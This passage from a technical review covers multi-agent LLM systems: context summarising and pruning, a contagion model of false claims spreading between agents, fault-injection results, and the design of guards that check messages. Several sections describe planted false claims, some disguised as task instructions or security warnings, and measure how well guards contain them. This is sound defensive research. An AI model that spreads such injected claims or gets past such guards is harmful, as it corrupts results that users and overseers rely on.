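A summary can replace a long history if it keeps what the recipient needs. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model directed a team of robots on rescue missions. It used 1.16 million tokens per run and completed 83.1% of rescues with the full history in its context, compared with 0.41 million tokens and 98.1% with a summary of the current state.

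Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested replacing the conversation history with the best possible summary. Models answered questions about budgets, stock levels and similar records over 100 turns, while a program kept an exact account of the current state. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. With the program's account instead, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini. The history included their own earlier mistakes, so the summary removed corrupt content as well as irrelevant content. A summary written by a language model would be less reliable.

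In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), model-written summaries led the agent that read them to answer more often but less accurately. Some summaries made definite claims about ambiguous information, and others left out important findings. A summary stored in memory can also keep influencing later work after the original text is gone.

Summaries are especially likely to omit a detail the recipient needs if the summarising model doesn't know the recipient's task. One user in Hayashi and Shin's test asked how to treat early signs of aging. In her history, she had said she preferred modern skincare to traditional remedies. The summary focused on her interest in art and omitted this preference, and both models chose the wrong reply. They chose correctly when given the sentences from her history that were most similar to her request. Across all 180 questions, the two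 methods performed about equally well, but the summarising model had to read the whole history, while the similarity search needed only a small model that compares texts.

### Pruning messages and links

Pruning removes material without rewriting it. A program can delete parts of a message, stop one agent's output from reaching another, or remove an agent.

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested several levels of pruning on six benchmarks. The best setting removed about a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents. Average accuracy rose from 89.63% to 90.71%, and token use fell by 25.10%. Removing 40% of the agents cut token use by 42.63%, but average accuracy fell to 88.71%. Most of that loss came from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where accuracy dropped by 6.52 points. The researchers suggest that agents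 in different roles contribute different parts of the coding and checking. Cutting half of the links instead of a quarter lowered accuracy and saved fewer tokens, since token use depends on how long the remaining messages are.

A system can also learn which links between agents to cut. In *SafeSieve* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model first judges which links look useful, and the results of completed runs gradually replace those judgements. The system averaged 94.01% accuracy while using 12.4% to 27.8% fewer tokens. But cutting a whole link based on its past usefulness also blocks the occasional important message it would have carried.

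Shortening messages does not always save tokens. *SWE-Pruner Pro* compared six earlier methods for pruning the context of coding agents, and four of them increased token use in at least one test, in one case by 190%. Token use probably rises because the agent has to fetch the removed content again.

### Predicting what the receiver will need

All of these methods depend on a guess about what the receiver will need. A guard can check whether the Boeing cost figure is accurate by comparing it with the filing, but whether the figure is relevant depends on what the Analyst will do next, which may not be settled until the Analyst has started work.

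The similarity search in Hayashi and Shin's test works like a relevance guard, and its results show how hard it is to guess what is relevant. It ranked sentences by their similarity to the request and passed on about 5% of the history. For 39% of the questions, that 5% included none of the relevant sentences. The task is even harder because about 99% of the history is irrelevant if only the marked passage counts as relevant. At least three quarters of the text the filter passed on was therefore irrelevant, even though its leak rate, measured in characters, was under 5%.

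A wrongly rejected sentence leaves no visible gap, because the remaining text is still readable, true and on topic. It will also pass a format check, which is why most of the failures in Zhou and colleagues' test with missing evidence were silent. In some of the conversations that Hayashi and Shin used, the user stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. On questions from these conversations, the similarity search did 16.7 points worse than the full history, and the summary did 33.3 points worse. The shortened text could keep the preference and lose the request to forget it, giving the wrong impression even though the user had said every sentence that got through.

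A language model used to filter out distracting text has to read that text, so it can be misled too. Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a model revises the prompt or keeps notes for later use. These methods often removed only part of the distracting text and sometimes discarded information that the task needed.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared full conversations with four much shorter versions and found that models often answered about as well with the shorter ones. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict, for each new request, whether the model needed to see its own earlier replies. One yes-or-no decision per request may be easier to get right than one per sentence, although a wrong "no" removes more text at once.

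### Letting the receiver ask

The receiver can also state what it needs before the sender writes anything. Chu and Shen tested this with two agents. One knew an error code, and the other had a manual listing a yes-or-no decision for each code. Messages could contain at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the agent with the error code sent it first, the team answered all 100 correctly. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the code takes 10 bits and the reply takes one, whereas a sender that doesn't know the code must send on the order of 1,024 bits to be reliable.

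Asking first was unnecessary when a compact encoding fit all of a 64-entry manual into a single message, and the receiver then answered every question correctly. Asking also didn't help the small model Gemma-4-E4B-it, which left the error code out of its request in 32 of 50 exchanges. Its teams did slightly worse with a request than without one.

### Information lost and information left unused

A wrong answer can mean that the message lacked the necessary information or that the receiver failed to use it. Chu and Shen separate the two cases with tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer. In one example, an agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each agent reports only the probability that the two match, both will say 50%, whatever they have seen. Both reports are accurate and relevant, but even together they don't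 show whether the customer received the right connector. The agents could determine that by telling each other the connector types.

They measure the loss as the difference between the smallest prediction error possible from the reports, *R*(*P*), and the smallest possible from all the evidence, *R*(*U*):

Δ = *R*(*P*) − *R*(*U*)

The error measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. In the connector example, *R*(*P*) is log 2, or about 0.69, and *R*(*U*) is 0, so the reports lose all the relevant information. In a larger version of the task, with 60 orders, combining the probability reports gave 44 correct answers, and forwarding the facts gave 60. No guard that reads only the reports could recover the missing facts. When several sensors measured the same machine independently, though, correctly combining their probability reports lost nothing.

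A receiver can also fail to use information that the message contains. When the manual had 1,024 entries, the compact encoding fitted all of them into 256 tokens, but the receiver still got 3 of 25 questions wrong. When the receiver could use up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning instead of 4,096, it got all 25 right, so the message had contained everything it needed.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in more realistic tasks. An agent using Qwen3.5-9B had to choose its next target and action when given no message, another agent's full context, or a short message written from that context. The table gives the share of steps on which it chose both correctly.

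| Benchmark | No message | Full context | Short message from a larger model | Short message from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |

On ContextBench, the full context included the material the short message was based on, but it more than halved the receiver's accuracy. Some of the short message's advantage came from the larger model's work, since a short message from a model of the receiver's size made the receiver perform worse than no message did. On ToolSandbox and BFCL, the receiver already had most of what it needed, and the larger model's messages made it perform worse. The ToolSandbox results cover only 72 steps, but the drop from 88.9%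 to 65.3% is about 17 steps, too many to dismiss easily.

Xie and colleagues explain these results by treating a message's value as the receiver's potential gain minus a "protocol tax", the extra error from having to interpret the message. A short message beats the full context when it reduces this tax by more than the receiver loses from omitted information and harder-to-use wording. The best choice therefore depends on the receiver as well as the content, and sending nothing is sometimes best.

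Xie and colleagues divide the remaining loss into three stages. Suppose the Analyst needs the 2023 cost figure. The Researcher may leave the year out of the message, the Analyst may overlook the year, or the Analyst may note the year and still calculate with the wrong column. To isolate the receiver's errors, Xie and colleagues gave the same message to different receivers. Some receivers identified the correct target and still took the wrong action. A guard with access to the filing could detect that the year is missing, and a shorter message might make the year harder to overlook, but checking the Researcher's message cannot prevent the Analyst from using the wrong column.

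## How far does a corrupt message spread?

A corrupt message may affect only the agent that accepts it, or it may spread to every other agent. How far it spreads depends on how many agents read each other's output, how readily they repeat what they read, and how often they drop or correct an error.

### A model of spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this process with a model similar to those used for epidemics. (This is not the team of Xie, Zhou and colleagues that proposed the protocol tax.) The model follows one false claim through a system whose agents exchange messages in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it doesn't count.

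The model has two parameters. The transmission probability, *β*, is the chance that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. (Some other papers use β for guard error rates, which are unrelated.) The recovery rate, *δ*, is the chance that an agent drops the claim from one round to the next, by correcting it or no longer using it. The probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t* is *sᵢ*(*t*).

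Suppose agent *i* reads agent *j*. The chance that *j* has the claim and passes it on is *βsⱼ*(*t*), so the chance that this link does not transmit it is 1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*). If the links act independently, the product of these terms over all the agents that *i* reads is the chance that none of them transmits the claim. The chance that at least one does is therefore

*fᵢ*(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ [1 − *βsⱼ*(*t*)]

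An agent has the claim in the next round if it already had it and kept it, or if it didn't have it and picked it up:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + [1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)]*fᵢ*(*t*)

This becomes simpler while the claim is rare. Almost every agent is still free of it, so 1 − *sᵢ*(*t*) is close to 1. Two links are unlikely to transmit it to the same agent at once, so *fᵢ*(*t*) is close to the sum of the separate chances:

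*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − *δ*)*sᵢ*(*t*) + *β* Σⱼ *sⱼ*(*t*)

The sum depends on who reads whom, and the spectral radius *ρ* summarises the long-run effect of this pattern in one number. If every agent starts with a number and in each round replaces it with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads, *ρ* is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. If five agents all read each other and each starts with 1, each has 4 after one round and 16 after two, so *ρ* = 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, and the coordinator starts with 1 and the workers with 0, each worker has 1 after one round and the coordinator has 4 after two. The numbers grow fourfold every two rounds, so *ρ* = 2.

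The claim therefore grows at first by a factor of about 1 − *δ* + *βρ* per round. This factor is greater than 1 when

*βρ* > *δ*

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a similar boundary, but its spectral radius already includes the strength of each agent's influence on the others.

### Five agents who all read each other

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. For a mesh, where every agent reads all the others, they obtained *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. This gives a growth factor of 0.975 + 0.37 × 4, or about 2.46 per round.

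If one of the five agents starts with the claim, mean adoption is 20%. After one round, that agent still has the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has it with probability 0.37. The mean is then (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5, or about 49%. The full equation gives 78% after two rounds and 92% after three. The growth factor alone would give 121% after two rounds, because it doesn't account for agents that already have the claim.

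The researchers fitted these values to the spread of a random codeword, not a false claim. They gave one agent the codeword, which had no meaning for the task, and counted another agent as an adopter if its output contained exactly that codeword. This makes adopters easy to count, but an agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, whereas it might doubt a cost figure. So *δ* measures how often agents stopped repeating a string, which may be very different from how often they correct a mistake. The estimate of *δ* is probably also too low, because once all five agents had the codeword, the researchers counted them as having it for the rest of the trial.

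The values also vary between layouts:

| Layout of five agents | *β* | *δ* | *ρ* | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Star (coordinator and four workers) | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |

Each agent in the chain reads one other agent, while each agent in the mesh reads four. *β* may be lower in the mesh because each message has less influence when an agent reads more of them. *βρ* is 1.48 for the mesh and 1.34 for the star, a much smaller difference than the one between their spectral radii. A designer therefore can't measure *β* in one layout and assume it will be the same in another.

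In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) put six copies of grok-4.3 into networks where each agent had two, four or five neighbours. They gave one agent a false claim and ran 36 tasks with made-up facts. In every network, one third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim, so the average number of agents that adopted it directly from the first agent rose in proportion to the number of neighbours, from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

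The share of agents that eventually adopted the claim rose less. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, 20% of the other agents adopted it when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% did when each had four or five. These figures would fit identical copies of a model either all accepting a claim or all rejecting it. If so, exposures through different links are not independent, and a second exposure adds little to the first.

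How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts, which the spectral radius does not account for. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in star-shaped teams built with two frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. Adoption reached 100% in both when the coordinator received the notice, but only 15.9% and 9.7% when a worker received it. The coordinator passes its output to everyone, while a worker's error spreads only if the coordinator accepts it.

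### A guard on every link

The model can be extended to include guards. Xie and colleagues do not report the following calculation, and it has not been tested on a real system. Suppose a guard on every link passes a share *l* of corrupt messages, and each of its decisions is independent of the others. The claim now crosses a link with probability *lβ* instead of *β*, so growth stops only if

*l* < *δ*/(*βρ*) = 0.025/(0.37 × 4) ≈ 0.017

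The guard may leak no more than about 1.7% of corrupt messages. The retail-task verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* leaked 39%. At that rate, the claim would still grow by a factor of about 1.6 per round.

The 1.7% limit is only as reliable as the estimate of *δ*. If *δ* were 0.015, the limit would be 1.0%, and at 0.035 it would be 2.4%. If agents often checked their sources, *δ* could be much higher, and the system could tolerate a much leakier guard.

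A guard can also be useful without stopping growth, because most jobs end after a few rounds. With a leak rate of 10%, the growth factor is 1.12. After five rounds, each of the four agents that started without the claim has a 19% chance of having it, compared with 97% without a guard. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a message-checking layer to a mesh. *βρ* still exceeded *δ*, but final adoption fell from 76% to between 8% and 17%, depending on how strict the layer was.

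The independence assumption is doubtful, because a guard that misses an error once will probably miss the same error again. At the other extreme, the guard makes the same decision every time it sees a given claim. A leak rate of 10% then means that one error in ten spreads as if there were no guard, while the other nine never leave the first agent. After five rounds, each of the other agents has, on average, a 10% chance of having the error. This is lower than the 19% above, because an independent guard can let through an error that it rejected in an earlier round. But repeating the check doesn't stop the errors that a consistent guard misses.

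The calculation also leaves out the false rejection rate. If agents correct each other through messages, a guard that rejects sound messages will block some corrections. That lowers *δ*, which tightens the limit on the leak rate.

### Errors in a one-way chain

The criterion fails for a one-way chain like the Boeing pipeline. The first agent reads nobody, so its number falls to 0 in the first round of the summing procedure. The second agent reads only the first, so its number falls to 0 a round later, and eventually every number is 0. The spectral radius is therefore 0, so *βρ* can't exceed *δ* and the criterion predicts that the error will fade. But 92% of the agents in Xie and colleagues' chain ended up with the codeword.

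The spectral radius describes growth that continues indefinitely, which requires a loop through which an error can return to an agent that has already passed it on. In a chain, an error passes each agent only once, but it may still reach the final report. Niu and colleagues' threshold does not cover such chains because it requires that every agent be able to reach every other. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic and say it is not a calibrated predictor of risk.

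Multiplying the probabilities along the path is more useful for a chain. If each hand-over passes an error with probability 0.92, the last of five agents receives it with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72%. Guards help more in a chain than in a mesh because the error has only one chance to cross each link. With independent guards that each miss 10% of errors, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.92)⁴, which is less than one in 10,000. If all four guards miss the same errors, it falls only to 0.1 × 0.92⁴, or about 7%.

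Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, apply this approach to more complicated workflows. They run the same task with and without an inserted error, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. From these pairs they estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. They then multiply the responses along every path from the error to the final answer and add up the paths:

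*S* = 1 + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

*W* contains the responses across single links, *W*² those across two links in a row, and so on up to *L*, the length of the longest path. If agents discuss a problem for a fixed number of rounds, the method counts each agent once per round. This turns the loop into a longer workflow without loops, so the sum always ends.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.84, where 1 means both put all the test conditions in the same order. A regression that predicted the final change directly averaged 0.47. The method predicts how much the output will change, as scored by another language model, and doesn't give the probability of a wrong answer. It also needs paired runs from the workflow, so a designer can't use it before building the system.

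These calculations all start from a single error, but agents can also introduce new ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *d* agents makes an error as 1 − (1 − *V*)ᵈ, if each does so independently with probability *V*. With four agents and an error rate of 5%, this is about 19%. The chance of a wrong result may be lower, because a later agent may correct an earlier agent's mistake.

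### Do errors grow or fade along a chain?

Later agents often repair mistakes, at least when they know the subject. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims and scored each claim from 0 (no hallucination) to 1 (the maximum) by comparing it with reference facts and asking a language model to judge it. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three.

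They also recorded what happened to individual claims between one agent and the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed the same | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in another way | 1.6% |

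Errors stayed the same or got worse in 28.6% of cases, far below the 92% transmission rate that Xie and colleagues fitted for codewords in a chain.

However, part of the improvement in the scores comes from the choice of models. The reported averages show that the main experiment always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and, in chains of three, LLaMA-3-70B third. The final score of 0.272 is therefore also LLaMA's average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a later position from that of a different model.

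A further test with all six orders of the three models helps separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of the model used. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 as the first agent, but chains that ended with it scored 0.326 and 0.338. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271. So errors did fade along the chain, but less than they appear to in the headline figures.

Despite the improvement, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in chains of three, partly because agents removed correct details along with wrong ones. A later agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, since a claim with no close match among the reference facts counts as unsupported.

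These chains gave later agents a better chance to correct errors than many real pipelines would. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and the questions covered subjects the models had learned in training. An agent that knows where photosynthesis takes place can correct a wrong answer without looking anything up. The Analyst in the Boeing pipeline can't do this with a cost figure, because it doesn't have the filing and probably didn't learn the number in training. The results also stop at three agents, although the experiment's design lists chains of five and seven and tests with deliberately inserted errors.

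### What happens to the task?

A corrupt message can spoil the final result even if it misleads just one agent, though some spread to several agents without spoiling it. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on the result by damaging messages in 100 tasks covering online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. They used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and repeated every combination three times. In the main experiment, they either blocked a request for work or interfered with the message that handed finished evidence to the next agent. They removed part of the evidence, changed it, replaced it with an old version, delayed it past its deadline or blocked it.

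Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target. In 89.4% of these cases, the fault had a recorded later effect on the system, and 80.2% of these cases ended in failure. In 1,457 runs, the task succeeded even though the fault had affected later work.

About a third of the failures lacked the records needed to determine whether they were silent. Of the 8,335 that had them, 20.7% were silent, and the share depended heavily on the type of fault:

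| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Some of the evidence was missing | 76.2% |
| The evidence had been changed | 26.3% |
| An old version replaced the evidence | 10.0% |
| The request never arrived | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrived or missed its deadline | 0% |

Missing evidence alone accounted for 69.6% of the silent failures. A message that never arrives is easier to notice because it usually leaves the receiver waiting, and the software can detect that with a timer.

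The most harmful type of damage varies with the task. The next table gives failure rates for a layout in which the last agent also received an undamaged copy of the evidence by another route.

| Task | Evidence changed | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Discussion forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |

The last three kinds of task required explicit evidence for the final decision, so removing part of that evidence nearly always caused failure. In the shopping tasks, an agent might already have completed the purchase or other action before the fault, but changed evidence made the final check fail. A guard tuned on one kind of task may therefore check for the wrong kind of damage on another.

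### When does a second path help?

The overall failure rate of 80.2% combines three layouts with very different results. In the Sequential layout, a Planner sends a request to a Worker, the Worker sends its evidence to a Verifier, and the Verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. In the Hierarchical layout, a Supervisor gives the Worker its task and checks the evidence itself. The Flat layout adds one link to the Sequential chain, so the Worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.

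Under faults, 53.0% of tasks succeeded in the Flat layout, 3.3% in the Sequential layout and 3.2% in the Hierarchical layout. Some tasks would have failed anyway, so Zhou and colleagues also looked only at tasks that had succeeded without a fault. Among these, faults caused 96.5% to 97.2% of runs to fail in the Sequential and Hierarchical layouts, depending on the model, and 36.8% to 61.6% in the Flat layout.

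The Flat layout's extra link helped only when the interference came after the Worker had produced the evidence. When the researchers blocked the message containing that evidence, the Flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the Sequential layout's. When they changed the evidence instead, Flat's advantage was 42.3 points. When they blocked the original request, or interfered with a tool result on its way back to the Worker, the difference was less than one point.

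Suppose the Researcher in the Boeing pipeline sends its cost figure to both the Analyst and the Writer. If the Analyst's copy gets lost, the Writer still has the figure. If the request to the Researcher gets lost, neither receives the figure, because the Researcher never looks it up. If the Researcher misreads the filing, both receive the same wrong figure, $71.2 billion. A second path protects only against failures that occur after the paths split.

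The two branches must also not share a fault. The main experiment damaged only one branch, which is close to the best case for the Flat layout. In a smaller test of repair methods, Zhou and colleagues corrupted every evidence path, and all 18 Flat-layout runs failed.

A system can sometimes recover without a second path if it can fetch the information again. In the website administration tasks, the Worker repeatedly opened pages and read tables. The researchers blocked a tool result in 110 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the Sequential and Hierarchical layouts. The Worker later received another table in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which it did not all failed. When the researchers blocked the finished evidence instead, the Worker had already stopped using its tools, and all 110 runs failed. On the forum, software and office tasks, agents did not fetch lost information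 again, and blocking a request or a tool result made every run fail.

Changing the model made much less difference than changing the layout, because a better model can't use evidence that never reaches it. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the Flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

The extra path did little to reduce silent failures. In the matched runs with complete detection records, the overall failure rate fell from 94.6% in the Sequential layout to 32.1% in the Flat layout, but the share of runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. Silent failures made up 51.6% of all failures in the Flat layout, compared with 18.6% in the Sequential one. Almost all the silent failures came from changed or missing evidence, which a guard would have to detect by examining the message's content.

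## How is a guard at a routing point built?

A guard usually runs several checks in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. Suppose the Researcher in the Boeing pipeline sends the Analyst this message: "Boeing's cost of goods sold this year was $71.2 billion. Supplier delays caused most of the increase." The message also has labels for its sender, receiver, task and version. The correct figure is $63.1 billion, and the explanation may or may not be right.

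### Interception and format checks

The guard has to get the message before the Analyst does. Programmers usually arrange this with middleware, software that handles whatever passes from one component to another. Every later check depends on this interception, which detects nothing by itself. Its main drawback is delay. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes two ways to check an agent's input. A blocking check finishes before the agent starts work, and a parallel check runs while the agent is working. The parallel check saves time, but the Analyst may compute a growth rate from the wrong figure before the check finishes.

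Next, the guard parses the message into fields that a program can read. This step catches messages that are cut off or unreadable. It takes almost no time if the sender fills in a fixed form. If the sender writes free text, a language model has to extract the fields, which takes longer, and the model may misread a sound message.

The guard can then check that every required field is there and that the message belongs to the current task, round and version. This catches a missing year, a duplicate, a superseded figure or a result from another company's report. It is also the obvious defence against missing evidence, the largest source of silent failures in the fault-injection study by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. But it can't tell whether a figure should be $71.2 billion or $63.1 billion, and a figure from the wrong filing will pass if the sender has labelled it as Boeing's. The check takes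 very little computation. Deciding which fields each hand-over needs is harder, because the guard will miss gaps if the list is too short and reject sound messages if it is too long.

### Separate claims

If a guard can only accept or reject a whole message, rejecting it over one bad figure also withholds the Researcher's other findings from the Analyst, even if they are correct. Some guards therefore split the message into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The Boeing message contains three: the cost was $71.2 billion, the cost rose, and supplier delays caused most of the rise.

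Splitting a message into claims lets the guard treat each claim differently, but it doesn't detect errors. It usually takes a call to a language model for every message, and the model can introduce new errors. If the Researcher gave the cost "excluding one-off charges" and the split version omits those words, the guard will check a claim that the Researcher never made.

### Comparison with evidence

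A program can check the cost against the filing and reject it if they don't match, much as Singh and Pawar's guards do. This takes little compute and is reliable for numbers that have a reference value, as long as someone keeps the references correct and up to date.

A guard can check text with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes a piece of evidence and a claim and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The model doesn't rely on exact word matches, so it can detect that "costs fell" contradicts "costs rose". It can't judge a claim for which it has no evidence, and it may miss that evidence supports a claim when this requires a calculation, such as working out a growth rate from two separate figures.

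Xie and colleagues, whose model of spread the previous section described, compared several models on claims taken mostly from real exchanges between agents. A small NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-small, wrongly marked 2.3% of the unsupported claims as supported and took 148 milliseconds. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, wrongly marked 20.5% and took 684 milliseconds. The reported percentages would fit a test set of only 52 claims, in which 2.3% would be a single mistake. Judging by the same percentages, the small model probably missed about half of the supported claims. Such a model works as a cautious first screen, but it leaves many supported claims for a check that needs more computation.

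### A model as judge

There is no reference value for the explanation about supplier delays, and the filing may not discuss it. The guard can give such claims to a language model, together with the task and any relevant evidence, and ask for a verdict. This judge can catch faulty reasoning, contradictions within a message and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. It can't reliably detect a plausible falsehood about something it has no information on, and it may make the same mistakes as the sender if both use the same model.

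A model acting as judge can also do more harm than the errors it is supposed to stop. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025; a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who ran the fault-injection study) tested two such judges in a debate where one agent deliberately argued for wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, GPT-4o agents scored 70.2% without a judge, 45.2% when each agent first judged the messages it received, and 38.6% when a separate inspector judged and rewrote messages. On mathematics problems the judges made little difference. Agents scored 45.2% without a judge, 49.3% when they judged messages themselves, and 44.7% with the inspector. The instructions warned the judges about a "vicious agent", which may have made them reject or rewrite sound answers. Newer models would probably do better.

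A classifier trained on past messages is an alternative that uses less compute, but it needs labelled examples and may fail on kinds of error missing from them. Classifiers and judges often return a score, so the designer also has to choose a cut-off.

### The verdict and the record

The guard then combines the results into a verdict. The simplest rule rejects a message that fails any check, but the wrongful rejections from each check accumulate. If five independent checks each reject 3% of sound messages, together they reject about 14%.

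The software also has to apply the verdict everywhere the message is stored. Pydantic describes how this can fail in its Python framework for building agents, which can run several guards in a chain. One guard may redact part of a prompt before the next one reads it. If a later guard then blocks the prompt, the original text stays in the message history, because the framework saves the redacted version only when the whole chain has finished. Pydantic advises putting the redacting guard last when this matters, although the earlier guards then read the unredacted text.

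Finally, the guard can record where each claim came from, when it arrived, what evidence the guard used and what it decided. If the Analyst later repeats the Researcher's cost figure, the guard can look up the earlier verdict. If a claim the guard passed turns out to be false, the record shows which agents received it. Keeping the record takes little computation, but matching a claim with its later restatements requires another comparison, which can go wrong.

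### The lineage graph

Xie and colleagues built a guard that combines most of these steps in middleware, leaving the agents' roles and connections unchanged. Without the guard, an error planted in one agent's instructions reached every agent in five of the six frameworks they tested, even in teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

The guard keeps its record as a lineage graph. Each node is a claim, stored with its source and time, and each edge shows that one claim supports or contradicts another. The graph keeps confirmed claims separate from unverified ones. A new claim starts as untrusted regardless of which agent made it, and can become confirmed only if it follows from confirmed claims or outside evidence supports it.

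When a message arrives, GPT-4o-mini splits it into claims, and the small NLI model compares each claim with the confirmed part of the graph. The guard then gives each claim one of three labels:

- **Green:** the claim follows from confirmed claims. The guard passes it and adds it to the confirmed part of the graph.
- **Red:** the claim contradicts a confirmed claim. The guard blocks it.
- **Yellow:** the confirmed claims neither support nor contradict it.

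A figure of $71.2 billion is Red if the graph already contains the figure from Boeing's filing, and Yellow if the graph has no cost figure for Boeing. The confirmed part of the graph has to be right, because if $71.2 billion were added there, the guard would start blocking the correct figure.

How the guard treats Yellow claims depends on its operating mode. The low-intervention mode, which appears in the results as Speed, passes them with an uncertainty tag. Balanced mode verifies those from agents that combine, summarise or decide on other agents' work, because these agents' mistakes reach more readers. It passes the rest with a tag. Strict mode verifies them all. To verify a claim, the guard searches a knowledge base that the researchers built, and GPT-4o-mini judges the claim against the search results. Claims it judges true become Green, and those it judges false become Red. If the evidence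 is inconclusive, the claim stays Yellow, and the guard passes it with a tag but doesn't add it to the confirmed claims.

A single Red claim stops the whole message. The guard sends the rejected claims back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite them. Xie and colleagues call this rollback, although it doesn't undo work that other agents have already done. In the Boeing example, the Researcher would get its cost claim back with the figure from the filing. It could then correct the claim and resubmit the message, which would go through the same checks.

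An agent might keep making the same claim, so the guard limits the number of attempts. Once the agent reaches the limit, the guard removes any claims still Red, marks any still Yellow as high-risk, and forwards what is left. This prevents one disputed claim from holding up the whole job.

The same software can process the logs of finished runs, including runs that had no guard. It can trace a false claim to the agent that introduced it, though by then it is too late to block any messages.

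### How well does it contain errors?

Xie and colleagues tested the guard in three frameworks: MetaGPT, where the agents form a chain; AutoGen, where they all read each other's messages; and LangGraph, where a supervisor directs the others. The tasks were data analysis, competition mathematics and school science questions. In each run, the researchers planted one false claim, stated plainly or presented as either an instruction that fitted the task or a security warning. They tested each operating mode in 1,080 runs.

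A run counted as contained if the final result was free of the planted claim. A run that produces nothing useful can also meet that condition, so the researchers separately counted results that were both uncontaminated and usable. The last two columns of the table are averages over these usable results.

| Defence | Contained | Contained and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
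| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Sender reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail (checks whole messages) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard (checks routing) | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Strict used 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed and contained another 5% of runs. It gained about one point over Balanced and used nearly twice as many tokens. Verifying only the claims of influential agents therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, at least in these teams.

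The averages somewhat overstate how well the guard worked against effective attacks, because a third of the runs used plainly stated false claims, which rarely affected the result even without a guard. The two disguised versions succeeded about 98% of the time without a guard in these three frameworks. For disguised claims alone, average containment was 86% for Speed, 90% for Balanced and 93% for Strict, compared with only 6% when senders reviewed their own messages.

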